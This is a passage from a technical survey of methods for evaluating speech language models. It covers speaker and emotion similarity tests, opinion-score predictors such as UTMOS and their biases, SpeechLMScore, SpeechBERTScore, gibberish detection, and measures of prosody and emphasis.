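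Hsu and colleagues checked the results against their listeners' ratings. The ratings cover 50 continuations from each of nine models, although their results table lists only eight. The raters compared each continuation with its prompt on one property and ignored everything else. A 5 meant the two were indistinguishable on that property, and a 1 meant the property was missing. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of continuations closer to the natural ending, and the second is the listeners' average rating.

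| | Emotion | Speaker | Background (other is random) | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | 55.0% / 1.88 | 55.0% / 1.94 | 55.5% / 1.36 | 53.0% / 1.82 |
| Spirit LM Expressive | 72.0% / 3.41 | 54.0% / 1.98 | 55.5% / 1.19 | 54.5% / 1.58 |
| TASTE | 95.0% / 3.68 | 100.0% / 4.37 | 54.5% / 1.60 | 57.5% / 2.29 |
| Flow-SLM-1B-ext | 93.0% / 3.80 | 98.0% / 4.20 | 86.5% / 2.00 | 85.0% / 3.08 |
| Llama-Mimi-1.3B | 93.0% / 3.78 | 90.0% / 4.14 | 90.0% / 2.21 | 78.5% / 3.11 |

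The results fit what is known about the models. Spirit LM Expressive keeps some of the emotion but not the speaker, because its synthesizer has only four voices. TASTE's speaker vector preserves the voice but not the background.

Scoring resynthesized speech with the same tests helps show which part of a system is at fault. When GSLM's tokenizer and synthesizer processed the real endings, only 58.5% passed the speaker test, so its language model had little chance of doing better. Resynthesis through Flow-SLM's codec preserved the room acoustics in about 97% of cases, but continuations preserved them in only 69.5% of cases with the smallest Flow-SLM and 85.0% with the largest. Flow-SLM's losses therefore come mainly from its language model.

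### How far the comparison agrees with listeners

In January 2026, Hsu and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation of 0.87 and a Spearman correlation of 0.76 between this measure and the listeners' ratings. The revised paper reports 0.81 and 0.70. Within single tasks, the measure ordered about 84% of pairs of models as listeners did, compared with 72% for the ordinary likelihood score. On the room task, however, likelihood did better, with about 86% compared with 71% for the embedding comparison.

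Most of this agreement comes from a wide gap between two groups of models. Averaged over the six properties, the four models with HuBERT tokens score between 51% and 59%, and listeners rate them between 1.7 and 2.1. Llama-Mimi and the two rated Flow-SLMs score between 87% and 90%, with ratings of 3.26 to 3.29. The measure clearly separates models that lose the speaker's voice from models that keep it. There is much less evidence that it can rank models within either group, which is what someone comparing checkpoints needs. Llama-Mimi's emotion score rose from 89.0% to 93.0% between the two versions of the paper, but with about 200 items, a change that small could be chance.

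The listeners' figures are uncertain too. If the 50 continuations were split evenly across six properties, each model's average for a property comes from about eight recordings.

The two background tasks pulled Llama-Mimi's average similarity rating down to 3.29. Its ratings for gender, speaker and emotion were all well above that, so the average does not mean that the speech sounded mediocre overall. On one of the background tasks, 90% of its continuations were closer to the natural ending, yet a rating of 2 means "clearly distinguishable with only minor attribute overlap". A continuation with faint traffic noise can be closer to a recording of traffic than to one of a barking dog and still sound nothing like the street in the prompt. It would help to report both the percentage correct and how close the continuation is to the natural ending.

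### Ways to pass with bad speech

Hsu and colleagues chose the embedding networks on the same items they then used to score the models. Picking the best of eight probably inflated the results on speech properties only slightly, because several networks scored near 100% on them. TitaNet picked the right emotion in 99.5% of items, more often than people did. A larger concern is that it may have done so by matching pitch range and loudness, which an opening and its natural ending share because they come from the same recording. Speaker embeddings capture average pitch well and pitch movement poorly, so a continuation at the right pitch but with a flat delivery might pass as happy. An evaluator could test for this by embedding new recordings in which the same person speaks happily at a low pitch and sadly at a high one.

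SALMon also changes one property at a time. Hsu and colleagues point out that it doesn't systematically test combinations, such as a new speaker in a noisy place. A network that recognises voices in clean recordings may fail when there is traffic noise in the background, and so may the speech model.

None of these scores measures whether the words make sense. Chou and colleagues removed both the semantic tokens and the training to predict several tokens ahead from the smallest Flow-SLM. Speaker similarity rose from 0.37 to 0.42, but transcript perplexity also rose, from 179 to 407, so the version that made less sense scored better on voice. A model that replayed the prompt would score higher still, so these scores need to be paired with a transcript measure and a check for copied speech.

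## Scoring a single recording with a trained model

A continuation can keep the prompt's voice, mood and room acoustics and still buzz, click or sound like a machine. To check for this, evaluators usually run each recording through a program that scores its quality. *VERSA* (2024) describes a toolkit that runs dozens of these programs and sorts them by what the evaluator has to supply. Of its measures, 25 need a matching reference, a good recording of the same speech. Another 11 accept a recording of something else or a different kind of material, such as text, and 22 need only the recording being scored.

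### Why a matching reference rarely helps

The oldest measures compare a damaged recording with the original. PESQ, designed for telephone networks, passes both through a model of human hearing and converts the differences into an estimated listener rating. STOI estimates intelligibility by measuring how closely the loudness of each frequency band follows the original over short stretches. Mel-cepstral distortion, common in text-to-speech research, describes the spectrum of each short frame with a few numbers and averages the distance between corresponding frames in the two recordings.

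PESQ and STOI work only if the two recordings line up in time. Saeki, Maiti and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SpeechBERTScore* with 2,500 distorted recordings that listeners had rated. With the clean originals as references, PESQ's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.84 and STOI's was 0.83. When the researchers changed the length of each reference by 1%, which is hard to hear, PESQ's correlation fell to 0.67 and STOI's to 0.25 or 0.34, depending on the direction of the change.

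Even a perfectly aligned reference is only one acceptable version of a sentence. In the same paper, 200 text-to-speech systems imitated one reader, whose recordings served as references. The difference in pitch between the synthetic and original speech had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with listeners' ratings of single recordings, compared with 0.33 for mel-cepstral distortion. Listeners evidently accept many intonations besides the reader's.

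With a continuation, the words differ too, so the distance between the two recordings is large whether or not the model's speech is good. Matching-reference measures are still useful for the resynthesized control row, where the original recording is the correct target. Even there, a synthesizer that shifts the timing slightly can get a bad score for speech that sounds fine.

Using a non-matching reference avoids having to choose the right words. *NORESQA* (2021) describes a network that estimates which of two recordings is cleaner and by how much, even if they contain different people saying different things. To score a continuation, the evaluator compares it with several clean recordings from any speech collection and averages the results. A follow-up, *Speech Quality Assessment through MOS using Non-Matching References* (2022), adapts the idea to estimate a mean opinion score. But most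 papers on speech generation use predictors that need no reference.

### What an opinion-score predictor learns

An opinion-score predictor is a network trained on recordings from past listening tests to predict each recording's average rating. The best known is UTMOS (Saeki, Xin and colleagues, 2022), an entry in the VoiceMOS Challenge competition. Its main training set, BVCC, contains English speech from 187 systems, some for text-to-speech and some for voice conversion (changing the voice in a recording to another person's).

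UTMOS passes the waveform through wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised network similar to HuBERT, which produces a vector for each frame. Further layers convert each vector to a score, and the average over all frames is the prediction. During training, the target for every frame is the rating of the whole recording. One part of the training loss penalises predictions that are far from the rating. Another penalises errors in the predicted difference between two recordings' scores, which helps the network rank them correctly. The network also receives a label for the listener whose rating it should predict. After training, this label is set to an artificial "mean listener".

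Other predictors were trained on other kinds of listening test. *NISQA* (Mittag, Naderi and colleagues, 2021) assesses faults in phone and internet calls. *DNSMOS* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2020) assesses software that removes background noise, and *DNSMOS P.835* (2021), by the same researchers, divides its output into three scores. *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025) covers music and other sounds as well as speech. UTMOSv2, the successor to UTMOS, adds an image-recognition network that examines pictures of the sound's spectrum (Baba, Nakata and colleagues, 2024, *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*).

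| Predictor | Speech that listeners rated | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | Text-to-speech and voice conversion | Naturalness |
| UTMOSv2 | The same, plus more text-to-speech and a re-test of the better systems | Naturalness |
| NISQA | Calls with noise, dropouts and compression | Overall quality, noisiness, coloration, discontinuity, loudness |
| DNSMOS P.835 | Noisy speech before and after noise removal | Quality of the speech, the background and the whole |
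| Audiobox Aesthetics | Speech, music and other sounds | Production quality, production complexity, enjoyment, usefulness |

The model estimates how listeners in its training tests would have rated the recording. UTMOS and NISQA were trained on different tests, so a 3.4 from one does not mean the same thing as a 3.4 from the other. Listeners' ratings also depend on which other systems were in the test, and this affects the scores that predictors learn to give, so the control row of real speech is important here too.

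### Performance on unfamiliar speech

In the 2022 challenge, UTMOS's predictions had a rank correlation with listeners' ratings of 0.94 by system and 0.90 by recording, which helped make it a standard measure. But 175 of the 187 systems in the test set were also in the training set, and all the ratings came from one large listening test. The overview *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025) therefore describes this track as "in-domain". A new speech language model is a different case, because neither the model nor its typical faults were in the training data.

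Huang, Cooper and Toda (2024) measured the effect in *MOS-Bench*. They trained predictors of the same basic design on each of eight collections of rated speech, then tested them on 17 test sets drawn from other collections or from held-out parts of the same ones. The correlations below are by recording, averaged over all 17 test sets. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

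| Training data | Rank correlation | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SOMOS (200 text-to-speech systems, one voice) | 0.38 | 1.09 |
| BVCC | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| NISQA | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| All eight collections | 0.69 | 0.66 |

An error of a whole point on a five-point scale makes the absolute score nearly useless, though the ranking can still be informative. The best single training set was NISQA, even though it has no synthetic speech. Training on synthetic speech gave no clear advantage on synthetic test sets, nor did training on Chinese speech give one on Chinese test sets. Huang and colleagues conclude that having varied faults in the training data matters more than having many synthesis systems. Pooling all the data raised the correlation, and even a random tenth of the pool was better for training than individual collections of similar size.

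*Layer-wise Analysis for Quality of Multilingual Synthesized Speech* (2025) likewise found that no predictor it tested was consistent across languages. Predictors can also be unreliable on accented speech within a single language. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), UTMOS's rank correlations with listeners on 400 accented recordings ranged from 0.24 to 0.51 across eight comparisons, and UTMOSv2's ranged from 0.07 to 0.34.

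Ranking also becomes harder when all the systems are good. The 2024 challenge used new listening tests restricted to BVCC's best systems. On the top 12%, UTMOS had a system-level rank correlation of 0.37 with the new ratings, against 0.85 for UTMOSv2. Listeners' original ratings of the same systems, from the test that included all 187, had a correlation of 0.70. UTMOSv2 is the better choice for comparing good systems, but 0.85 probably overstates its performance on a new model, because UTMOSv2's training data included BVCC and another re-test of the top half of BVCC's systems.

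*Neural Networks for Text-to-Speech Evaluation* (Trofimenko, Kocharyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict which of two recordings listeners had rated higher. It was right 74% of the time on SOMOS, and its mistakes were mostly on pairs rated less than 0.3 points apart, where people hardly agree either. Two checkpoints of one model may be even closer than that. The network also did poorly on short, quiet faults such as clicks.

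Some variation comes from the software. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) reports that UTMOSv2 gave noticeably different scores to the same file over ten runs, probably because it picks random stretches of the recording for its image network. Baba and colleagues averaged over five sets of random picks in their own experiments, and an evaluator should do the same or fix the random seed. Two other predictors, WVMOS and TorchAudio-Squim, gave short clips disproportionately high scores, and WVMOS sometimes went above 5.

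### Changing one property at a time

Correlations don't show which properties of speech a predictor responds to. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues, 2026) compares how controlled changes to Japanese speech affect people's ratings and predictors' scores. Fifteen native speakers each rated all 656 recordings for naturalness and were told to consider both sound quality and prosody. The six predictors were UTMOS, UTMOSv2, NISQA, DNSMOS and two versions of SHEET, one trained only on BVCC (SHEET-BV) and the other on the eight collections in MOS-Bench (SHEET-MB).

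For the first group of recordings, the researchers took five sentences from each of four speakers and damaged the sound with clipping (cutting off the loudest parts of the waveform), background noise or heavy MP3 compression, each at two strengths.

The second group had damaged prosody. In Japanese, each word has a pattern of high and low pitch, and a wrong pattern can produce a different word. For example, "hashi" can mean "chopsticks" or "bridge", depending on the pitch. The researchers used a text-to-speech system with adjustable pitch patterns to swap high and low in either 10–20% or 80–90% of phrases. The words, voice and sound quality otherwise stayed the same. The table gives some of the average scores.

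| Recording | Listeners | UTMOS | UTMOSv2 | NISQA | DNSMOS | SHEET-MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | 3.49 | 3.35 | 3.65 | 4.56 | 3.81 | 4.63 |
| Natural, light clipping | 1.73 | 1.90 | 2.56 | 2.26 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Natural, heavy noise | 1.57 | 1.53 | 2.19 | 2.24 | 2.67 | 2.92 |
| Natural, strongest MP3 compression | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 1.39 | 2.85 | 3.76 |
| Synthetic, predicted accents | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.56 | 3.81 | 3.82 | 4.63 |
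| Synthetic, 10–20% of phrases wrong | 3.19 | 3.43 | 3.62 | 3.74 | 3.81 | 4.63 |
| Synthetic, 80–90% of phrases wrong | 2.16 | 3.47 | 3.61 | 3.84 | 3.83 | 4.63 |

For damaged sound, the predictors mostly ranked the seven conditions as listeners did. Five of the six had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.96, although DNSMOS gave lightly clipped speech a score of 3.40 and listeners gave it 1.73. SHEET-MB reached only 0.75, mainly because it scored strongly compressed speech too high. It was trained on all eight collections, which gives the best average in MOS-Bench but evidently does not guarantee good results on a particular fault.

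The accent errors lowered listeners' ratings by 1.84 points but changed no predictor's score by more than about 0.1. Five of the six predictors scored the worst version higher than the unaltered one, though by amounts too small to matter. A speech language model could therefore put the stress on the wrong part of nearly every phrase and still score about the same on these measures.

None of the predictors had trained on spoken Japanese, which may explain some of this, but probably not all of it. Ratings in the training data rarely separate bad prosody from bad sound, so training on them does little to teach a network the difference. *Prominence and Boundary Strength Modulation in Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports a similar result. Changing the stress and phrasing requested from a text-to-speech system altered the speech but hardly affected UTMOSv2's scores. The speaker accounted for 90.3%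 of the variation in those scores, and the choice of system for 1.3%.

Takagi and colleagues' third group of recordings helps explain why speakers matter so much. In it, twenty people with very different voices read the same sentences. The researchers correlated the scores with each speaker's average pitch, pitch variation, and reading time.

| Correlation with | Listeners | UTMOS | UTMOSv2 | NISQA | DNSMOS | SHEET-MB |
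|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | −0.06 | −0.53 | −0.72 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 0.55 |
| Variation in pitch | 0.48 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| Time taken | −0.52 | 0.21 | −0.30 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.42 |

Listeners had no preference for high or low voices, but most predictors gave low voices better scores. Listeners preferred livelier and quicker readers, but the predictors' scores either did not vary with these qualities or varied inconsistently. SHEET-MB instead gave high voices better scores, possibly because its training data includes singing, where high notes often get good ratings.

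The researchers also shifted the pitch of recordings by factors from 0.5 to 2, and most predictors again favoured the lower-pitched versions. When the researchers changed the speed instead, listeners liked the recordings less the further they moved from a roughly normal rate. The predictors' scores had no comparably clear peak.

UTMOS's bias is surprising because its developers had tried to prevent a similar one. They trained it on extra copies of recordings with the pitch shifted by up to three semitones and the speed changed by up to 10%, and gave each copy the original recording's rating. These changes may have been too small to remove the association between voices and ratings.

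This matters when comparing speech language models, because each may generate a different mix of voices. A model that often drifts from a woman's voice to a man's could score higher on UTMOSv2 just because of that fault. Using the same prompts for every model helps only if the models keep the prompt's voice. It is worth measuring the average pitch of each model's output before treating a small difference in predicted score as a difference in quality.

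### High scores for bad speech

In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) deliberately searched for bad speech that gets good scores. They took 30 clean recordings with UTMOS scores above 4 and made 50 small adjustments to each, chosen to damage the sound as much as possible without lowering the score. The resulting audio was badly degraded, but its scores stayed close to the original, whereas random noise lowers both quality and score. This happened whether they altered the waveform itself, its spectrum, or the internal vectors of the EnCodec codec. They judged the damage by PESQ, for which they had matching references, and by their own inspection.

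The opposite attack, lowering the score without changing the quality, was harder. In the most successful version, UTMOS fell from 4.30 to 1.36, but 14 listeners also lowered their ratings, from 4.46 to 3.11.

The result doesn't rule out using UTMOS to score finished speech, because ordinary models aren't optimized to exploit its weaknesses. As with speaker similarity, the risk arises when developers train a model to raise its UTMOS score or keep only the highest-scoring continuations. In those cases, the evaluation should use a different predictor.

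Synthetic speech may also outscore a human voice just by sounding clean. In *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish*, Ozkose, Kahraman and Haznedaroglu (2026) scored six system configurations and a real speaker on 300 sentences. A relative of DNSMOS gave the real speaker 3.60 and VITS, an older system, 4.23. The best synthetic voice also beat the real one on UTMOSv2, by 3.44 to 3.08, and on Audiobox's production quality, by 7.83 to 7.66. The researchers conclude that such predictors favour smooth, noise-free audio over realism. However, they ran no listening test, and people sometimes prefer synthetic speech too. In the Japanese study, listeners rated the unaltered synthetic recordings at 4.00 and the natural ones at 3.49, although the sentences and speakers differed.

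Length affected scores in the Turkish test too. UTMOSv2 gave the real speaker 3.12 for long sentences and 2.91 for short ones, so clips from the models and the real speaker should be similar in length.

### SpeechLMScore

Ratings are expensive to collect, and predictors trained on them often fail on new kinds of speech. Maiti, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *SpeechLMScore*, avoided ratings altogether. Their measure converts a recording to tokens $d_1,\dots,d_T$ and computes their average log-probability under a separate speech language model:

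$$\text{SpeechLMScore} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(d_i \mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1}).$$

This is the negative log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so a higher score means more predictable speech. One outside model scores every system's output, instead of each system scoring its own, so systems with different tokenizers, or none, can be compared on the same scale. The standard version uses GSLM's language model and 50 HuBERT tokens from the network's third layer.

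If a recording becomes four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −2.30 and −1.61, and the score is their average, −1.50. A droning recording whose tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 gets a much better score of −0.16.

On all 7,106 recordings in BVCC, the standard version's rank correlation with listeners' scores was 0.75 by system and 0.47 by recording, even though it uses no listener ratings. On the challenge's test set, a version that kept repeated tokens, which preserve the length of each sound, reached 0.75 by system. DNSMOS's speech score reached 0.68, and a predictor trained on ratings from the same listening test reached 0.94.

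The correlation varies widely around this average. For systems from voice-conversion competitions, the standard version's correlation was 0.83, but for ten newer text-to-speech systems it was only 0.44. Saeki and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 on SOMOS, where 200 systems share one voice and one vocoder. These systems differ mainly in prosody, which 50 tokens can hardly represent. Maiti and colleagues noticed that the score depends more on fluency than on pitch.

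The droning example points to a second weakness: bland or repetitive speech can score well because it is easy to predict, as with the perplexity of a transcript. Keeping repeated tokens improves the correlation with listeners' judgments, but it could also give a long held vowel or a stretch of silence a very good score. This is a particular problem for speech language models because their developers can lower the temperature to get more predictable tokens. A model built like GSLM may also have an unfair advantage if it generates sequences to which GSLM assigns high probability. Here too, the target should be the score of real speech.

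The direction of the score also needs checking. The logarithm of a probability can't be positive, yet the Turkish benchmark lists SpeechLMScores from 1.59 to 1.73 and treats the highest as the best. If the software reversed the sign, which seems likely, VITS was the worst system on this measure, and the other five configurations produced speech more predictable than the real speaker's, which scored 1.70. Scoring real speech and the same speech with its segments shuffled would show whether higher or lower scores are better.

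### SpeechBERTScore

SpeechBERTScore returns to matching references but drops the requirement that the recordings line up. It adapts BERTScore, a measure for comparing texts by the embeddings of their words. A self-supervised network converts the generated recording to frame embeddings $\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_N$ and the reference to $z_1,\dots,z_M$. For each generated frame, the program finds the most similar frame anywhere in the reference, then averages the similarities:

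$$\text{SpeechBERTScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\cos(\hat z_i, z_j).$$

If the best matches for three generated frames have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is their average, 0.7. The third frame might come from a mispronounced sound that occurs nowhere in the reference.

On 1,000 SOMOS recordings, SpeechBERTScore had a rank correlation with listeners' ratings of 0.76 by system and 0.56 by recording. The correlations were 0.58 and 0.34 for UTMOS, and 0.52 and 0.33 for mel-cepstral distortion. The lead over UTMOS may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Trofimenko and colleagues report a system-level correlation of 0.81 for UTMOS on SOMOS, possibly because they averaged more recordings per system than the five or so available here.

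The measure transferred well to Chinese, with system-level correlations of up to 0.89. It was also less affected by a 1% change in the length of the references, which lowered its correlation from 0.87 to about 0.80. Its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of network. Embeddings from EnCodec, which has to preserve every acoustic detail, gave a correlation of only 0.07 on single SOMOS recordings.

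Because the average runs only over generated frames, leaving out parts of the reference doesn't lower the score. If a system stopped halfway through the sentence or said its first phrase twice, every frame it generated could still have a good match in the reference. Saeki and colleagues also tried versions that count the missing parts, but the version without them agreed best with listeners on their data, where the systems presumably seldom skipped words.

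SpeechBERTScore is better suited to the resynthesized control row, or to models that also read given text aloud, than to open-ended continuations. It can still be computed when the reference contains different words, but most sounds of a language recur within a few sentences, so many frames will match reasonably well even if the two recordings are unrelated.

### Fluent gibberish

A generative model can also produce clean, natural-sounding speech that contains no words. In *Are These Even Words?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) made such speech with LipDiffuser, a system that normally generates a voice to match a silent video of someone talking. They used the model from an earlier stage of its training, which receives a speaker embedding but no information about what to say, so it produces speech-like nonsense in a convincing voice.

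The researchers compared this gibberish with real talks and with the same talks under loud background noise. The opinion-score predictors UTMOSv2 and DistillMOS could not separate the gibberish from the real talks, and neither could SpeechLMScore, although it uses a language model. The two methods that separated them best were the log-perplexity of TWIST and a speech recogniser followed by the text model GPT-2.

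Both of these measure how plausible a sequence is, as SpeechLMScore does, so the difference must come from the tokens and the language model. SpeechLMScore takes its tokens from HuBERT's third layer because scores from that layer agreed well with listeners' quality ratings. Deeper layers carry more information about words. Using the sixth layer instead raised the score's rank correlation with phone errors in LipDiffuser's ordinary output from 0.41 to 0.56, but the score still could not clearly separate gibberish from speech. TWIST reached 0.71, probably partly because it began as a text model.

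The researchers also tested less extreme cases. Ten people transcribed 125 recordings from several systems that generate speech from silent video, and their word error rates measured how intelligible each recording was. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with those error rates.

| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| QuartzNet (recogniser) + GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| TWIST | 0.53 |
| Parakeet (recogniser) + GPT-2 | 0.51 |
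| SpeechLMScore, sixth layer | 0.38 |
| SpeechLMScore, third layer | 0.28 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.13 |
| DistillMOS | 0.02 |

DistillMOS scores are almost useless for judging whether people can understand the speech. Parakeet is a better recogniser than QuartzNet but did worse at detecting gibberish, probably because it corrects more of the unclear sounds before GPT-2 receives the text. A weaker recogniser is therefore the better choice for this task.

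## Measuring prosody, non-verbal sounds and turn-taking

Wrong pitch accents barely changed the scores from the opinion-score predictors that Takagi and colleagues tested, so evaluators who care about delivery need to measure it directly. Pitch, loudness and timing are easy to extract from a recording, but deciding what their values should be is much harder, because even a fixed sentence can be said well in several ways.

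### Pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pauses

In a voiced sound such as a vowel, the waveform nearly repeats each time the vocal folds open. A pitch tracker finds the delay at which a short frame best matches a shifted copy of itself. A delay of 5 milliseconds means 200 repetitions a second, or 200 hertz. This rate is the fundamental frequency, usually written F0. Trackers sometimes pick twice the correct delay, which halves the measured pitch. Sounds such as "s" have no pitch, so programs leave those frames out. People hear pitch in ratios, so comparisons often use a logarithmic scale such as semitones. A rise from 100 to 150 hertz and one from 200 to 300 hertz are both about seven semitones.

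To measure loudness, a program averages the squared samples in each frame and converts the result to decibels. This figure also depends on the distance to the microphone, so it makes sense to subtract each recording's average before comparing them.

Measuring speaking rate and pauses also requires the words. *Seamless* (2023), which introduced a family of speech translation models, describes a toolkit for both. The toolkit estimates the number of syllables from the transcript and divides it by the time when a voice activity detector finds speech. If a seven-second clip has 24 syllables and one second of pauses, the rate is 24 / 6 = 4 syllables a second. The detector also measures the length of each pause, and an aligner matches words to times to show which words the pause falls between.

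The toolkit compares a pause in the original speech with one in the translation by multiplying two numbers. The first is the shorter pause's length divided by the longer one's. The second is the share of corresponding words that fall on the same side of the pause in both recordings. If the pauses last 0.4 and 0.5 seconds and 90% of corresponding words fall on the same side, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

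These measures correlate only modestly with listeners' ratings. On English–Spanish pairs, ratings of rhythmic similarity had a rank correlation of 0.41 with similarity in phonemes per second, 0.25 with similarity in syllables per second, and 0.18 with the pause score. The researchers still chose syllables because they thought that unit would work best across languages.

A continuation has no counterpart to match word by word. An evaluator can still compare its speaking rate and pitch range with the prompt's, and check how often it pauses inside a phrase compared with real speech. (ProsAudit does not cover the pauses in a model's own speech.)

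### Why pitch error penalises a valid reading

The standard pitch measure compares a generated sentence with one recording of a person saying it. After aligning the two in time, a program computes the root mean square error over the $T$ frames in which both have a pitch:

$$\text{F0-RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t - r_t)^2},$$

where $f_t$ is the pitch of the generated speech and $r_t$ that of the reference. Many researchers use logarithms of the pitch instead.

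In "I never said he stole my bag", stressing "he" suggests that someone else stole the bag, while stressing "stole" suggests that he may only have borrowed it. The pitches below, in hertz, are invented and simplified to one value per word.

| Reading | I | never | said | he | stole | my | bag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, stress on "he" | 120 | 120 | 120 | 180 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
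| Stress on "stole" | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 180 | 120 | 120 | 32 |
| No stress at all | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 23 |

The lively, valid reading has a larger error than the monotone because it differs from the reference on two words and the monotone on only one. Correlating the pitch curves does not help, since the two stressed readings have a correlation of −0.17.

Results from real systems are no better. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (Ulgen, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared both measures with listeners' ratings on SOMOS. At the system level, the ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with the error in log pitch and 0.07 with the correlation between pitch curves, neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

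### Predicting how similar two deliveries sound

AutoPCP, also from *Seamless*, predicts how similar people would find the prosody of two recordings. For each of five languages translated into English, annotators rated how similar the overall manner was in nearly 800 pairs of recordings. The researchers trained a small network to predict these ratings from embeddings of the two recordings. They also trained it to score real pairs from multilingual videos above pairs they made by recombining recordings with similar meanings.

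On single pairs, AutoPCP's rank correlation with the annotators' median rating was 0.49, about the same as the 0.46 for one annotator against the others. Cosine similarity between the same embeddings reached only 0.31. At the system level, the correlation was 0.65 for AutoPCP and 0.84 for a single annotator. A system here is a combination of data source and method of producing the audio, so these figures may partly reflect differences between the sources.

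AutoPCP's network was trained on pairs of utterances with the same meaning in two different languages. A continuation has new content in the same language as the prompt, so it is unclear how accurate AutoPCP is on such pairs. It is better suited to the resynthesized control row, although that isn't a translation either.

Prosody scores can also depend on how well a system copies the speaker's voice. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) computed 46 measures, including AutoPCP and similarities in pitch and energy, for 1,248 combinations of model and language. On read speech, the prosody and speaker measures ranked systems so similarly that the researchers merged them into one group. On spontaneous speech the correlation was weaker, at about 0.75. The researchers suggest that read speech varies too little in prosody to separate the two kinds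 of measure, and that models which clone a voice well tend to copy its prosody too. On audiobook prompts, a prosody score may therefore add little information beyond the speaker similarity score.

### Testing emphasis

A similarity score for a whole utterance does not show which word the speaker stressed. *EmphAssess* (de Seyssel, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models that repeat or translate speech keep the stress on the right word. It uses 299 sentences, stressed in different ways to make 913 versions, each synthesized in four voices.

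The pipeline first transcribes the model's output and finds where each word starts and ends. The EmphaClass classifier then labels every 20-millisecond frame as emphasised or not, and a word counts as emphasised if more than half of its frames are. Next, a word aligner from machine translation finds the output word that corresponds to the emphasised input word, so the test also works on paraphrases. The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detected emphases that are correct) with recall (the share of expected emphases that the pipeline finds).

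The pipeline scored 89% on the original recordings, which is the practical ceiling. Speech resynthesized by GSLM's tokenizer and synthesizer scored 42%, while pGSLM, which has separate pitch and duration streams, scored 88%. The test is therefore a useful addition to the resynthesized control row.

Errors by the EmphaClass classifier limit the test. De Seyssel and colleagues report an F1 of 93.5% on their synthetic recordings and 78.4% on natural, expressive ones. The 78.4% is inconsistent with the precision of 56.9% and recall of 76.9% reported with it, which give an F1 of about 65%. If that precision is correct, more than four in ten of the words that EmphaClass marks as stressed in natural speech are not stressed.

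Native speakers who marked the stressed words in the synthetic English recordings were more cautious than the classifier. Their precision was 86%, but they missed half the stresses (50% recall). The classifier evidently detected many of those, so a model can get credit for emphasis too faint for listeners to notice. The researchers recommend using the classifier only with their own benchmark. In a free continuation, there is also no expected stressed word to check against.

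*StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) tests whether models can infer a sentence's meaning from which words are stressed. A professional actor recorded each sentence with at least two stress patterns, such as "I didn't take your book" stressing either "your" or "book". The model receives one recording and chooses between two meanings, so guessing would score 50%. People chose correctly 92.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.5% and the audio version of GPT-4o scored 68.8%, while five of the other six existing models scored between 49.5% and 56.8%.

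WhiStress, a recogniser that also marks stressed words, passed its transcript to the text version of GPT-4o, and together they scored 83.4%, higher than any single system tested. Understanding stress does not guarantee producing it, but an evaluator could adapt this chain to generated speech by giving a text model the prompt and the stress-marked continuation and asking whether the stress fits. This would judge the stress in context, which pitch error cannot do. The evaluator should first check the detected stresses on a sample of the generated speech.

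### Predicting prosody tokens from the text

Ulgen and colleagues avoid the single reference with TTScore-pro, which estimates how likely a pitch pattern is for a given text. They take prosody tokens from FACodec, a codec trained to separate pitch from words and other acoustic detail, and reduce them to one token per phoneme. A network trained on 960 hours of audiobooks reads the phonemes $x$ and predicts the tokens $f_1,\dots,f_L$. The score is their average log-probability:

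$$\text{TTScore-pro} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p(f_i \mid f_1,\dots,f_{i-1}, x).$$

This measure conditions on the text, unlike SpeechLMScore, where improbable words can lower the score. It also allows several readings of a sentence, since stress on "he" and stress on "stole" can both be reasonably probable. For a continuation, a speech recogniser would have to supply the text.

To check that the score responds to pitch, the researchers resynthesized recordings with the pitch curve turned upside down or reversed in time. Scores fell overall, but the distributions for correct and damaged pitch overlapped, so the measure is more useful for comparing averages than for judging single recordings.

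The measure agrees only weakly with listeners. At the system level, its correlation with naturalness ratings was 0.25 on SOMOS and 0.45 on the 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge systems. For single SOMOS recordings, it was 0.06. On ten recent systems ranked by public preference votes, the correlation was again 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.76. Ulgen and colleagues treat this last result as evidence that the measure matches human preferences, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion, since it includes both moderate negative and strong positive correlations.

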